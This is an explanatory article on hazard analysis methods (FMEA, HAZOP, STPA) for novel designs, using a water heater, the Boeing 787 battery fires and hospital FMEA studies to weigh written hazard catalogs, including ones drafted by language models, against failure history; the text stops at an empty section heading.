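# Using AI systems to generate hazard analyses of novel designs

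## Hazard analysis, its three main methods, and the record of past failures

In a hazard analysis, engineers carry out a structured search for a design's hazards, their causes and their remedies before any harm has happened. Safety standards for cars, aircraft and railways prescribe it, and makers of medical devices and chemical plants also rely on it. A team goes through the drawings, asks what could go wrong, and fills in a table. Much of what goes into the table comes from earlier designs. Diemert and Weber (2023) note in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* that analysts commonly consult their experience with similar systems and data on past mishaps. Analysts have little such experience or data to consult when a design is the first of its kind.

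### Losses, hazards and failure history

A loss is harm to something that people value, such as a death, an injury, a wrecked vehicle or a failed mission. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, define a hazard as a state of a system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. In their example of a nuclear power plant near a city, the hazard is the escape of radioactive material and the loss is the deaths downwind. The escape is the hazard because the plant's engineers can control it, while they cannot control the wind and may have no say over where the city stands.

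On this definition, a leaking brake line is a possible cause of a hazard (the vehicle getting too close to an obstacle), not a hazard itself. The US military standard MIL-STD-882E, quoted in SEBoK's *System Safety*, defines a hazard more broadly as any real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, which might well include a leaking brake line. The stricter definition is useful in practice because it keeps the list of hazards short (Leveson and Thomas advise no more than about seven to ten) and leaves the analyst free to look for causes nobody has thought of yet.

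Failure history is the record of what has gone wrong in service: accidents, recalls, incident reports and maintenance data. The record is long for some products. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams downloaded 8,753 US consumer product recalls dating from June 1973 to September 2023. Engineers can condense such records into a hazard catalog, a list of known hazards and failure modes for a class of designs, and check each new design against it. Car makers and their suppliers keep something similar. *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), from VDA QMC, the quality center of the German automotive industry association, describes "baseline" analyses that record a company's lessons from previous developments and serve as the starting point for each new project.

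A novel design is one whose components, arrangement or use differ so much from earlier ones that little failure history applies. *Analysis of Systemic Failures in Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* (Perreault and Gallegos, 2026) points out that most complex systems add some innovation to a proven platform, and proposes sorting a design's elements by how new they are. An element is "New" if the organization has not used it before but others have, "Difficult" if it is an old element in changed conditions, and "Unique" if it is the first of its kind, with no reference designs or market data. The paper's example of a unique element is a liquid lens that engineers considered for mobile optical scanning. The lens looked attractive but failed to meet the temperature and vibration requirements, because it had limits that nobody knew about at the start.

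### One small system

A water heater is a familiar machine, which makes it a good example for showing how the methods work. Diemert and Weber used one in 2023 to try out a chatbot as an assistant in hazard analysis. The simplest version has a tank, a heating element, a thermometer and a controller. The controller compares the thermometer's reading with a setpoint, and while the water is too cold it sends an "enable" signal that keeps the heating element on. Water enters at between 5 and 60 °C and flows out as fast as it flows in. The hazard is that water leaves the tank at more than 90 °C, and the obvious loss is that someone is scalded. Suppose the setpoint is 75 °C.

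### FMEA

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the ways each part can fail and traces the effects on the whole system. The US military introduced it in 1949. According to Thomas's *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2012), the aerospace industry adopted it in the 1960s, including for the Apollo program, and by the 1970s it was also used in civil aviation, car making and offshore oil.

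The engineers begin by choosing a system and listing its parts or functions. For each one they write down the failure modes, meaning the ways in which it could fail to do its job. They trace what each failure would do to the rest of the system and to the user, and they look for its causes. Then they score it. Severity (S) measures how bad the effect would be, occurrence (O) how likely the cause is, and detection (D) how hard it would be to notice the problem in time. Each score commonly runs from 1 to 10, and the product of the three is the risk priority number:

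RPN = S × O × D

The engineers sort the failures by this number, change the design to deal with those above a threshold, and score again. One row for the water heater might look like this, with illustrative scores.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part and function | Thermometer; measures the water temperature for the controller |
| Failure mode | Reads 20 °C too low |
| Effect | The heating element stays on and water leaves the tank at 95 °C |
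| Cause | Corrosion in the connector adds electrical resistance, which this type of sensor registers as cold |
| Severity | 9 |
| Occurrence | 4 |
| Detection | 6 |
| Risk priority number | 9 × 4 × 6 = 216 |
| Action | Fit a sealed connector |

If the sealed connector lowers occurrence from 4 to 2, the risk priority number falls to 108. Severity stays the same because water at 95 °C still scalds whoever touches it. Perreault and Gallegos remark that engineers generally find severity harder to reduce.

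The risk priority number looks more exact than it is. Perreault and Gallegos reproduce rows from a leading maker of medical devices. In one, an algorithm draws a border in the wrong place on a video image and the user misinterprets the result; this has the top severity of 10 and a risk priority number of 90. In another, the system overheats and shuts down, with a severity of 8 and a risk priority number of 200. Ranked by risk priority number, the shutdown deserves attention first. In a third row, software might overload the processor and crash the system. The team gave it a detection score of 1 because tests were planned, so the risk priority number was only 40 and the risk counted as acceptable. The tests proved ineffective, and the company had to correct the fault in a later release. The joint American and German automotive handbook of 2019 replaced the risk priority number, as VDA QMC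 explains, with an "action priority", a grade that engineers read off a table instead of multiplying.

FMEA also considers failures one at a time. In a fault tree diagram that Thomas reprints from an early Bell Laboratories study, a hot water tank ruptures only if the relief valve fails to lift and something else goes wrong, such as a temperature device failing to actuate the controller. Neither failure would look catastrophic in an FMEA table, which lists each one on its own row.

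### HAZOP

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, comes from the chemical industry of the 1970s. It starts from deviations in a process, so the analysts do not need to know which part will break. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes four steps. An organization defines the scope and assembles a team of specialists who know the system's design, operation and maintenance. The team divides the system into elements, or nodes, and draws how they connect. It then works through the possible deviations at each node, and for every deviation that matters it records the hazard, the causes and the possible mitigations.

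The team finds deviations by pairing a process parameter, such as temperature, pressure or flow, with a guide word from a short standard list, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "as well as", "early" or "late". *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) describes the guide words as a way to stimulate ideas and start a discussion.

For the water heater, "temperature" and "more" combine to give the deviation "outlet temperature too high". The team might list causes such as a thermometer that reads low, or a relay that sticks and keeps the heating element on regardless of what the controller does. The consequences are scalding and, at higher temperatures, steam and pressure. The team would have to write "none" under safeguards, since nothing in the simple design acts independently of the controller. The action would be to add a cut-out switch that interrupts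 the power at, say, 85 °C. "Flow" and "reverse" give another deviation, hot water running back into the cold supply pipe, which an engineer going down a list of parts could easily miss.

This thoroughness takes a lot of work. Guiochet applied an adapted HAZOP to a robot that helps elderly patients stand up. That single task had nine conditions, such as "the robot is in front of the patient", and applying six guide words to each gave 54 deviations to discuss. He adds that there is no systematic procedure for adapting the guide words to a new domain, and that the result depends heavily on the analysts and their choice of parameters.

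### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the youngest of the three methods, grew out of accidents in which no component failed. Leveson and Thomas recount the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines when sensitive sensors in the legs detected landing. The sensors were also known to produce a false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements omitted this. The software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 meters above the surface, even though the sensors, legs and software had all worked as designed.

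STPA treats safety as a control problem. Its basic unit is the control loop, in which a controller sends commands to a process, receives feedback about it, and keeps an internal picture of the process's state. Leveson and Thomas call this picture the process model. For a human operator, it is what the operator believes about the process. The analysis has four steps.

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
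2. They draw the system as a set of control loops.
3. They take each command in turn and ask when it would be unsafe. There are four ways: the controller does not give a command that safety requires, it gives one that causes a hazard, it gives one too early, too late or out of order, or it holds one too long or stops it too soon. Each case that leads to a hazard is an unsafe control action.
4. They look for the reasons why the controller might act in this way, or why a safe command might not take effect.

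The simple water heater has one controller and one command, the enable signal. If the controller never sends the signal, the water stays cold, which is a nuisance but does not lead to the hazard. If it sends the signal for too long, the water overheats. The unsafe control action is therefore that the controller continues to provide the enable signal when the outlet water is about to pass 90 °C. The corresponding design constraint is that the controller must stop the signal before the outlet water reaches 90 °C.

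The controller might break that constraint because of the faulty connector from the FMEA table, but it could also do so when every part works. Suppose the thermometer sits near the bottom of the tank, where the cold water comes in, while hot water rises and collects at the top, by the outlet. The thermometer correctly measures 70 °C at the bottom, the controller correctly keeps the heating element on, and the water at the outlet climbs past 90 °C. Because no part has failed, a conventional FMEA has no obvious row for this case. A good HAZOP team might find it under "temperature too high" if somebody thought of the layers in the tank. In STPA, the analyst finds it by asking how the controller's information about the water could differ from the water's actual state. The answer adds a requirement that the controller receive the temperature at the outlet. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024)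 traces the lander's crash in the same way, from the command that disabled the thrusters back to a false "on the ground" state in the computer, and from there to the signal that the vibrating legs produced.

The method's control-loop diagrams show who commands what, but they typically leave out physical layout, such as which components sit close together or how a fire would spread. For novel hardware, these details may matter most.

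Road vehicles have their own procedure, the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) required by the standard ISO 26262. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the driving situation arises and how well the driver could still control the vehicle. Together, these ratings determine the hazard's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which ranges from A to D, with D requiring the strictest design measures.

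### What each method takes from past failures

The three methods need different things before they can start, and they lean on the past to different degrees.

FMEA needs a fairly complete list of parts or functions, and of the three methods it draws most visibly on failure history. Engineers first use that history to identify failure modes. They know that connectors corrode and relays stick because these parts have done so before, and a baseline FMEA already lists such failure modes. They use the history again to estimate how often a failure will occur, which they need for the occurrence score. NASA's *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment* (2024) allows this estimate to come from qualitative judgment, failure-rate data, or test or performance data. Accendo Reliability's *The Scale from Remote to Certain* recommends using the field history of similar items,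 but acknowledges that some subjectivity will always remain because teams carry out FMEAs on new designs and new applications.

Occurrence is especially hard to rank for a new part. The car industry's standard attaches numerical probabilities to the occurrence ranks, but *A Tool for Ensuring Consistent Occurrence Ranking in FMEAs* (Itabashi-Campbell, 2008) reports that engineers without field data relied on verbal criteria or intuition, and their rankings often varied widely within and between projects. The paper proposes a multiple-choice questionnaire that computes the rank. This can make engineers agree with one another, but it cannot supply the missing failure frequency, so the risk priority number for a novel part still contains at least one factor that is largely a guess.

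HAZOP needs a drawing of the process and its operating parameters. Its guide words don't depend on past failures, so a team can consider a deviation such as "more temperature" even for a machine that nobody has built. The team relies on experience to say what could cause the deviation and whether the safeguards would hold. A team with no experience of anything similar can still generate every deviation on the list, but it will have less to write in the columns for causes and consequences.

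Of the three methods, STPA depends least on the record of past failures. It starts from a model of who controls what, which Leveson and Thomas recommend drawing while the design is still a concept, before anyone has chosen the parts. This makes it the natural candidate for novel designs. But its last step still requires knowledge of how things go wrong in the world. An analyst who does not know that hot water rises will not think of the misplaced thermometer, and someone had to know that unfolding legs shake the sensors. STPA is therefore more reliable for deciding where to look for problems than for identifying them, and some problems appear only in tests or in service, whichever method the team uses.

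### Meeting a specification and doing no harm

People often use "checking a design" to mean either of two tasks. One is to check the design against its specification, the finite list of things it must do. A test or a calculation can usually settle each item. The other is to check all the effects the design will have on its users, bystanders and anything nearby, which is much harder because nobody has a list of those effects.

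The water heater illustrates the difference. Suppose its specification calls for water at 75 °C and never above 90 °C, and the heater meets it perfectly for twenty years. Water at 75 °C still burns skin almost at once. An owner who lowers the setpoint to 40 °C prevents the burns but allows the growth of *Legionella*, bacteria that multiply in lukewarm water and cause a dangerous pneumonia. Checking the heater against the 90 °C limit would reveal neither problem. Diemert and Weber ended their description of the heater by stating that there are no other dangerous events. That simplification is reasonable for a controlled trial, but it turns an open-ended search for hazards into a much narrower one.

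Real products have caused harm while working as designed. Window blinds go up and down as their makers intended, but Collier and colleagues cite reports that their cords have strangled hundreds of children since the 1970s. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Its thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft on the runway, could deploy only when switches registered weight on the wheels, because reversers that open in flight can bring an aircraft down. The touchdown was soft and there was a crosswind, so the switches did not activate and the interlock kept the reversers shut, as its specification required. The pilots, who expected the reversers to open as usual, applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and collided with a highway embankment.

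The choice of method does not remove this difficulty, and some definitions make it worse. Perreault and Gallegos define a failure mode as a failure to meet a requirement, and hold that an entry engineers cannot trace to a requirement is either invalid or badly defined. This rule would clarify many FMEAs, including some of the muddled rows they reproduce, but it would also exclude every harm that nobody had thought to write a requirement against. Engineers should add the missing requirement, but someone has to think of the harm first. For familiar products, engineers can find many of the harms in the failure history, which would show, for example, that a cord had strangled a child. A novel design has no such history, so its engineers must search among its effects with whatever general knowledge they have.

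A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next words. Given a design description and suitable instructions, it can write an FMEA table, a set of HAZOP deviations or a list of unsafe control actions. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast-growing literature in which models draft the losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints of an STPA while engineers supply the judgment.

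The text that AI models learn from includes much engineering knowledge and many accounts of accidents, so a model might be able to produce a hazard catalog for a kind of machine that has never been in service. Could such a catalog replace the failure history that a novel design lacks? And if an AI system produced the design, how far can anyone trust an AI system to find its hazards?

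## What a record of failures supplies that an analysis on paper does not

Engineers use failure history to learn that a failure mechanism exists, to estimate how often it occurs, to check how accurate their predictions have been, and to reassure themselves that no large hazard remains. A hazard catalog written in advance could serve some of these purposes much better than others, so whether it could replace failure history depends on the purpose.

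### Four uses of the record

Suppose the maker of the water heater has kept service records on 10,000 units for ten years. The engineers learn from the records that connectors corrode and make the thermometer read low. They count 40 such cases in 876 million heater-hours, or about one per 22 million hours. If they kept their old FMEA tables, they can compare the occurrence scores with the count to see whether their analysts tend to guess high or low. No tank has exploded in the ten years, which is some evidence that the design has no common way of exploding, including ways nobody has thought of.

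A catalog can supply at least some knowledge of mechanisms. Corrosion follows from chemistry and hot water rises in any tank, so a person or a language model with this knowledge can list both before anyone builds a water heater. Researchers can compare analysts' lists with incident records to investigate how many of the right mechanisms an analyst would think of.

Failure frequencies are harder to determine. A catalog can quote a rate measured on a similar connector in similar water, but for a part that has never been in service, any rate it gives is an estimate whose accuracy depends on the estimator's judgment.

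Comparing predictions with outcomes is the only way to learn how good an estimator is. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, describes analysts as developing judgment through such feedback. It argues that giving an AI system more documents would not make up for the missing feedback. This may be too strong, since accident reports record outcomes that researchers can use to test a model's predictions. But such a test measures the model only on the kinds of designs that have a record.

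Even a perfect score would prove less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its applications so far. For someone who began with no opinion about the method, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the probability of success on the next attempt after ten successes in ten attempts is 11/12. So if ten hazard catalogs written by the same method for ten designs all turned out to contain every serious hazard, there would still be a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh would omit one. The formula also assumes that the eleventh design resembles the first ten, which a novel design by definition does not.

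A catalog of hazards cannot supply direct evidence that no major hazard has been missed. An analyst can write "no further hazards found" even after a poor search. Siddique points out that nobody can verify before deployment that an analysis has found every failure that could lead to harm. Hours of safe operation do provide evidence that no major hazard remains, but it accumulates slowly.

### How many hours a low failure rate takes

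Suppose a machine fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without such a failure is

P(no failures in T hours) = e^(−λT)

The higher the rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. To find the upper bound on the rate at 95% confidence, take the rate at which the clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/T

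A thousand failure-free hours therefore rule out, at this level of confidence, only failure rates above three per thousand hours. Supporting a claim of one failure per billion hours requires about three billion failure-free hours.

| Experience without a dangerous failure | Hours | Upper bound on the rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype for six weeks | 1,000 | One per 333 hours |
| One water heater for ten years | 87,600 | One per 29,200 hours |
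| 1,000 airliners flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years | 90 million | One per 30 million hours |
| 10,000 water heaters for ten years | 876 million | One per 292 million hours |
| What a claim of one per billion hours needs | 3 billion | One per billion hours |

Littlewood and Strigini cite one failure per billion hours as the usual limit for catastrophic failure conditions in civil aircraft. They defend it as reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But over its whole working life, the airliner fleet in the table would accumulate only 3% of the hours needed to demonstrate that rate.

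The bound of 3/T is also the best case, because it assumes no failures. A single failure raises it to about 4.7/T. The hours must come from machines used the way future ones will be, and if engineers change the design, they have to argue that the old hours still apply.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long a test would have to run before the first failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, the mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. The expected wait is therefore 1,141,550 years with one unit on test, or 114 years with 10,000 units.

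Littlewood and Strigini prefer a calculation that starts from what the observer believed before the test. For an observer who starts in near-complete ignorance, the probability that a system with t₀ clean hours behind it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a system has run for a thousand hours without failing, that record justifies even odds that it will run for another thousand without failing. Any much stronger claim has to rest partly on a belief that came from somewhere other than the test. For example, an engineer who needs a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand must essentially believe in the million hours before the test begins.

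A hazard catalog could enter the calculation through this belief. For a familiar product, an engineer can base the belief on the record of similar products. For a novel one, the engineer might argue that a thorough search of the design found no serious hazards that the designers had not dealt with. The strength of that argument depends on how earlier searches of the same kind turned out, so the lack of a track record for such searches weakens it too.

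Engineers can avoid the long tests by measuring how often each part fails and calculating how often the whole system will. If each of two backup units has one chance in 10,000 of failing during a flight, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in 100 million. That result depends on the failures being independent. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version of a program fails once per 100,000 hours, so independence predicts that two versions will fail together about once per ten billion hours. If the true figure were once per ten million hours, the predicted rate would be too low by a factor of a thousand, and the engineers would have no data showing the error, because even a test lasting a hundred years would most likely show no joint failure.

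Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the subject two decades later and found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made it feasible to simulate very long tests, but the simulation itself might not be trustworthy. They also rejected a view that others had attributed to them, that one numerical limit applies to every system. Many novel products don't need a failure rate anywhere near as low as one per billion hours. To support a claim of one failure per 100,000 hours, a company needs 300,000 hours of operation without a failure, which a hundred units can accumulate in about four months. The limit matters most for designs that could kill many people at once or that exist in very small numbers.

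### Beliefs that were reasonable and false

The statistics don't explain why a careful analysis of a well-understood machine would miss anything important. John Downer, a sociologist of technology, offers an answer in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), based on a detailed study of the Aloha Airlines Flight 243 accident. In April 1988, an 18-foot strip of fuselage tore off the plane, a Boeing 737, at 24,000 feet above Hawaii. The pilots landed, but a flight attendant had been swept out of the cabin and died.

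Boeing had designed the fuselage to fail safely. Straps divided the skin into ten-inch panels, so that a tear would stop at a strap and a small flap would open and release the pressure. The design tolerated cracks of up to 40 inches, and engineers believed that no crack could grow from invisible to that length between two inspections. To test the design, they had pressurized and depressurized half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the design life, and found no major cracks.

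The test section was new, its sheets were properly glued, and it stood in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and had made short flights through salt air throughout its service, and its poorly bonded sheets let salt water in. Tiny cracks formed at neighboring rivets in a row, then suddenly joined into a crack longer than the straps could contain. Engineers already knew about such cracks but did not consider them a significant danger.

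Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one that happens because a technical belief turns out to be false even though there were good reasons to hold it. No test fully reproduces the world, so engineers must choose which conditions matter, and they choose using the same theories they are trying to test. He expects such accidents to be more common in innovative designs, which go beyond what anybody has experienced. He also expects them to recur until engineers find the cause and learn from it.

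Downer's later term is "rational accidents", which is also the title of his book. He explains it in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. To build a system that fails once in 10,000 hours, engineers must anticipate the conditions that arise once in 10,000 hours. Each further tenfold increase in reliability requires them to anticipate conditions ten times rarer as well. Long before they reach one failure in a billion hours, they have probably left something important out of their tests and models.

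By this reasoning, airliners should be much less reliable than they are. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) attributes their reliability to how little their designs change. Regulators officially judge a new airliner by tests and calculations, but Downer argues that they mainly look at how its predecessors performed and check that the changes will do no harm, a process he calls "actuarial more than it is predictive". Manufacturers put composite materials and electronic flight controls into airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades. The specific lessons investigators learn from each accident stay useful because the next model is nearly the same machine.

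His counterexample is Concorde, which departed from the usual design in its wings, alloys, speed and altitude. It had one fatal crash in 27 years, but it made only about 50,000 flights. Even if every flight had been safe, the 3/T rule would have given an upper bound on its crash rate of about one per 17,000 flights. The Boeing 737 made thousands of times as many flights over the same period.

People die when an industry learns from failures in service. In a *Book Review* of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, Downer notes that commercial aviation had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, and that the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 a year. An industry that starts with a novel design and plans to learn only from service should expect similar losses.

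Downer's explanation is convincing for airliners, though small changes are not automatically safe. Littlewood and Strigini note that reinforcing one part of a mechanical structure can redirect strain to another part not designed to bear it. It is less clear how many accidents belong in Downer's category. The sociologist Barry Turner, whose work Downer discusses, found that unheeded warnings had preceded the disasters he studied, and he called them "failures of foresight". *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) likewise calls it a common misconception that catastrophes such as Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were freak accidents arising from inherently unforeseeable interactions. If these writers are right about most disasters, better analysis on paper could prevent many of them.

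### Old mechanisms in new machines

A catalog of known failures could plausibly cover most of the important hazards in a new design, because designers rarely invent new physics. They combine motors, valves, batteries, alloys and software, all of which have long histories of failure. Even when a design as a whole has no failure history, nearly every part of it may have a record in some other industry.

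According to Downer's paper on the Aloha accident, engineers were already studying metal fatigue in 1849, because sound-looking machine parts were breaking as they aged, and by the 1870s they had carefully documented how various alloys failed. In 1954, fatigue destroyed two de Havilland Comets, early jet airliners, within four months. Stress had concentrated at the corners of their squarish windows, and the manufacturer's pressure tests had not revealed the problem. The mechanism had been on record for about a century, so someone who knew that record could have listed "fatigue cracks starting where stress concentrates" as a hazard for the first pressurized jet airliner, but nobody could have learned from it how many flights the airliner would last.

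Hazard analysis also does not always need that number. The remedy for the Comet was a window with rounded corners, and for the water heater it was an independent cut-out switch. Where a remedy is cheap, engineers can adopt it as soon as they know the mechanism is possible. STPA takes this approach and requires no failure statistics.

Failure history also has faults. It omits mechanisms that have not yet caused trouble, and companies keep much of it private. Siddique notes that outsiders usually cannot access incident databases because of liability and intellectual property. In practice, the alternative to a written catalog may therefore be a thin record, or another company's record that the team is not allowed to read.

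A language model could help here because a design team knows only its own field and perhaps one or two neighboring ones. A model trained on accident reports, textbooks and recall notices from many industries might connect a new surgical robot with something that went wrong in an elevator or a paper mill. Experiments would have to show how often models make such connections. The statistics of rare failures don't limit how many real hazards a well-read analyst can name, since the 3/T bound applies only to claims about a rate.

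This argument is weakest where it moves from known parts to their combinations. The conditions that led to the Aloha fuselage's failure were all ordinary. Downer lists the aircraft's age, its salty surroundings and its faulty bonding, and says that together these set it apart from the test section. Suppose a catalog for fuselages contains fifty such familiar conditions. They form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. A model could write an entry for every set of three, including the dangerous one, but no engineering team could investigate them all, and a longer catalog would make choosing among them harder. To choose, the team needs some idea of which combinations are likely and which are severe, and it would normally get that from experience.

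Designers can check some combinations by calculation or with a cheap test, and can prevent others by keeping parts physically separate. The recombination argument is therefore strongest for designs with few interactions, or with interactions that engineers understand well, and weakest where many parts share heat, vibration, power or a small space.

### The battery of the Boeing 787

The lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787 are a fair test of both positions because they were a familiar technology used in a new setting. On January 7, 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston's airport. The airline had received the aircraft only 18 days earlier, according to Scientific American's *How Lithium Ion Batteries Grounded the Dreamliner*. Later that month, another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after a battery warning, and the US Federal Aviation Administration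 (FAA) grounded the model.

A short circuit inside one of the battery's eight cells had started the Boston fire. The cell overheated, and its heat made the neighboring cells fail and produce more heat, a process called thermal runaway. Boeing had considered short circuits in its safety assessment but, according to AIN's *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire* (2014), assumed that one would make only the affected cell vent and would not cause a fire. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had given no engineering justification for this assumption and had not considered what would happen if it was wrong.

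Manufacturers in other industries already knew of the danger. In August 2006 Dell recalled about 4.1 million laptop batteries because they could overheat and catch fire. The FAA's 2007 special conditions for the 787 battery mentioned that telephone makers and the electric vehicle industry had noted safety problems with lithium-ion batteries, and required a design that precluded self-sustaining, uncontrolled rises in temperature. A catalog drawn from other industries could have listed this mechanism years before the fire, so the recombination argument is right about the mechanism's existence.

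An analysis on paper does much less well at estimating the failure rate. In AIN's *Boeing, FAA Describe 787 Battery Certification Process* (2013), Boeing's Mike Sinnett says the company estimated one short circuit per ten million flight hours. Boeing based this on experience with other types of batteries and on the supplier's record of 14,000 lithium-ion cells and "millions of operating hours". By the 3/T rule, supporting that estimate requires 30 million hours without a failure, in batteries built and used like those in the aircraft. Quartz's *The one-in-a-billion risk of battery fire that happened twice in 52,000* reports that the estimate for an actual fire was even lower, under one in a billion hours.

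The fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours when the two batteries failed. If the true rate of such failures had been one in ten million hours, the chance of two or more in that time would have been about one in 74,000. The Japan Transport Safety Board later counted three cases of overheating cells in under 250,000 flight hours, a rate at least 120 times the estimate. Service experience can expose a gross underestimate this quickly, but it is very slow to prove that a rate is low. Confirming the lower estimate would have taken billions of hours.

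The case fits Downer's theory only partly, and Turner's "failure of foresight" seems to describe it better. Sinnett said that Boeing could not account for every possible cause of a short circuit, which is close to Downer's point about the limits of tests. But a belief held without a stated justification, and despite warnings from other industries, was hardly reasonable at the time. The NTSB's *Boeing 787 Battery Fire* blames Boeing for failing to design against the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for failing to notice.

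It is harder to say whether a catalog would have prevented the fire. The FAA had already included the danger in its requirements for this battery, and Boeing's assumption still got through. Another document with the same warning might also have had no effect, particularly beside a supplier's reassuring record. A more specific entry, stating that one shorted cell can set off its neighbors, would have directly contradicted the assumption and given the engineers a reason to test it. The Japanese investigators criticized Boeing's testing for not simulating the battery's actual configuration in the aircraft, and their copy of the fault tree did not assess the risk of heat spreading. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the NTSB asked the FAA to have a test developed to show how a battery behaves after an internal short circuit. Such a test can show that one cell's failure can spread to others,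 though it cannot establish a rate of one in ten million hours.

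## How complete and consistent hazard analyses by people are

Boeing's safety assessment of the 787 battery was written by experienced engineers, yet it contained an unjustified assumption. An AI-written hazard catalog would be an alternative to human analyses like this one, so its value depends partly on how many hazards human teams find and whether two teams find the same ones. Researchers have measured both, mostly in hospitals, which adopted FMEA from industry and can compare its results with their incident reports.

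### Two teams, one process

*Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?* (Nada Shebl, Bryony Dean Franklin and Nick Barber, 2009) reports an experiment in which two teams from the same London hospital trust separately carried out an FMEA of one process, the use of the intravenous antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin in adult inpatients. Shebl (2010) describes the experiment in full in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*. Each team had seven members, including at least one senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse, and met four times for 90 minutes. The researchers gave both teams the same first and last steps of the process, ground rules and ten-point scales. The hospitals also shared antibiotic guidelines.

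The teams mapped the process in much the same way, and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 failures appeared on both lists. Shebl reports this as an overlap of 17%, dividing by the 100 entries on the two lists combined, but the shared failures make up 34% of each list. The count of 17 depends on lenient matching. One team wrote that staff might not check the results of a bacterial culture before starting treatment, the other that they might not send a sample for culture, and Shebl counted these as the same failure. She found it difficult to compare the lists directly because one team often went into more detail than the other.

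The scores differed even more. For the 17 shared failures, the risk priority numbers added up to 1,165 for one team and 4,518 for the other. The first team gave treating the wrong patient a score of 12, and the second gave it 168. Multiplying the three ratings enlarges such differences. A team that rates a failure 4 on all three scales gets a risk priority number of 64, while a team that rates it 6 gets 216. No failure appeared in both teams' top five. If the hospital had acted on every failure with a risk priority number of at least 168, it would have dealt with three failures from the first list and 34 from the second.

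Some of the differences probably came from who was on each team. The team with a laboratory manager made laboratory analysis a separate step, while the team with four pharmacists included two pharmacy reviews. None of the participants had taken part in an FMEA before, so trained safety engineers might agree more closely.

Members of a single team also disagree about scores. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021), seven people at a British cancer center first scored 34 failure modes on their own. For half of these, their scores differed by more than five points on at least one of the ten-point scales. *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis: an empirical analysis of failure mode scoring procedures* (Ashley and Armitage, 2010) also found considerable variation between team members, and showed that different ways of combining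 their scores can produce different priorities.

A finished hazard table may not show where the analysts disagreed. In *A technology-specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists scored the failures independently and the team settled the differences by discussion, but nobody formally recorded those differences.

### What finished analyses left out

Two teams can agree and still miss the same hazard, so the London researchers also compared the teams' lists with incident reports from the wards. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) found 22 relevant reports from January 2006 to January 2009. The teams had listed the types of failure described in 13 of them (59%). Of the other nine, seven were about omitted doses and two were about a doctor prescribing the wrong route for the drug.

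Omitted doses were the most commonly reported failure, and 14 health professionals had not listed them, although they had listed some of the possible reasons for one, such as a drug being out of stock. One team had also listed *giving* the drug by the wrong route, but not *prescribing* it that way. A more lenient judge might therefore credit the teams with 15 of the 22 incidents.

The teams' frequency estimates also matched the reports poorly. The only failure that they expected every three or four days was "rare" in the incident database. But such databases miss many incidents. Shebl and colleagues cite one comparison in which routine reporting picked up only about 6% of the harmful events that researchers found by reviewing patient records. So a failure that the teams listed may be real even if no report matches it, although a reported incident missing from their lists is still good evidence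 of an omission.

Gilmore and Rowbottom made a similar comparison for lung radiotherapy. Their team's final list had 36 failure modes, and the center had 38 relevant incident reports from two years in which it treated 750 patients. Thirteen of the reports (34%) matched nothing on the list. Most of these omissions were relatively minor, since nine of the 13 reports concerned delays or appointment times. The others concerned two missed imaging checks, a patient who did not hear about a change in treatment, and a technical fault that the manufacturer considered rare and unpredictable.

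In both studies, people analyzed a familiar procedure at their own workplace, so a team with a novel design would probably miss more.

### Hazards missed in chemical plants

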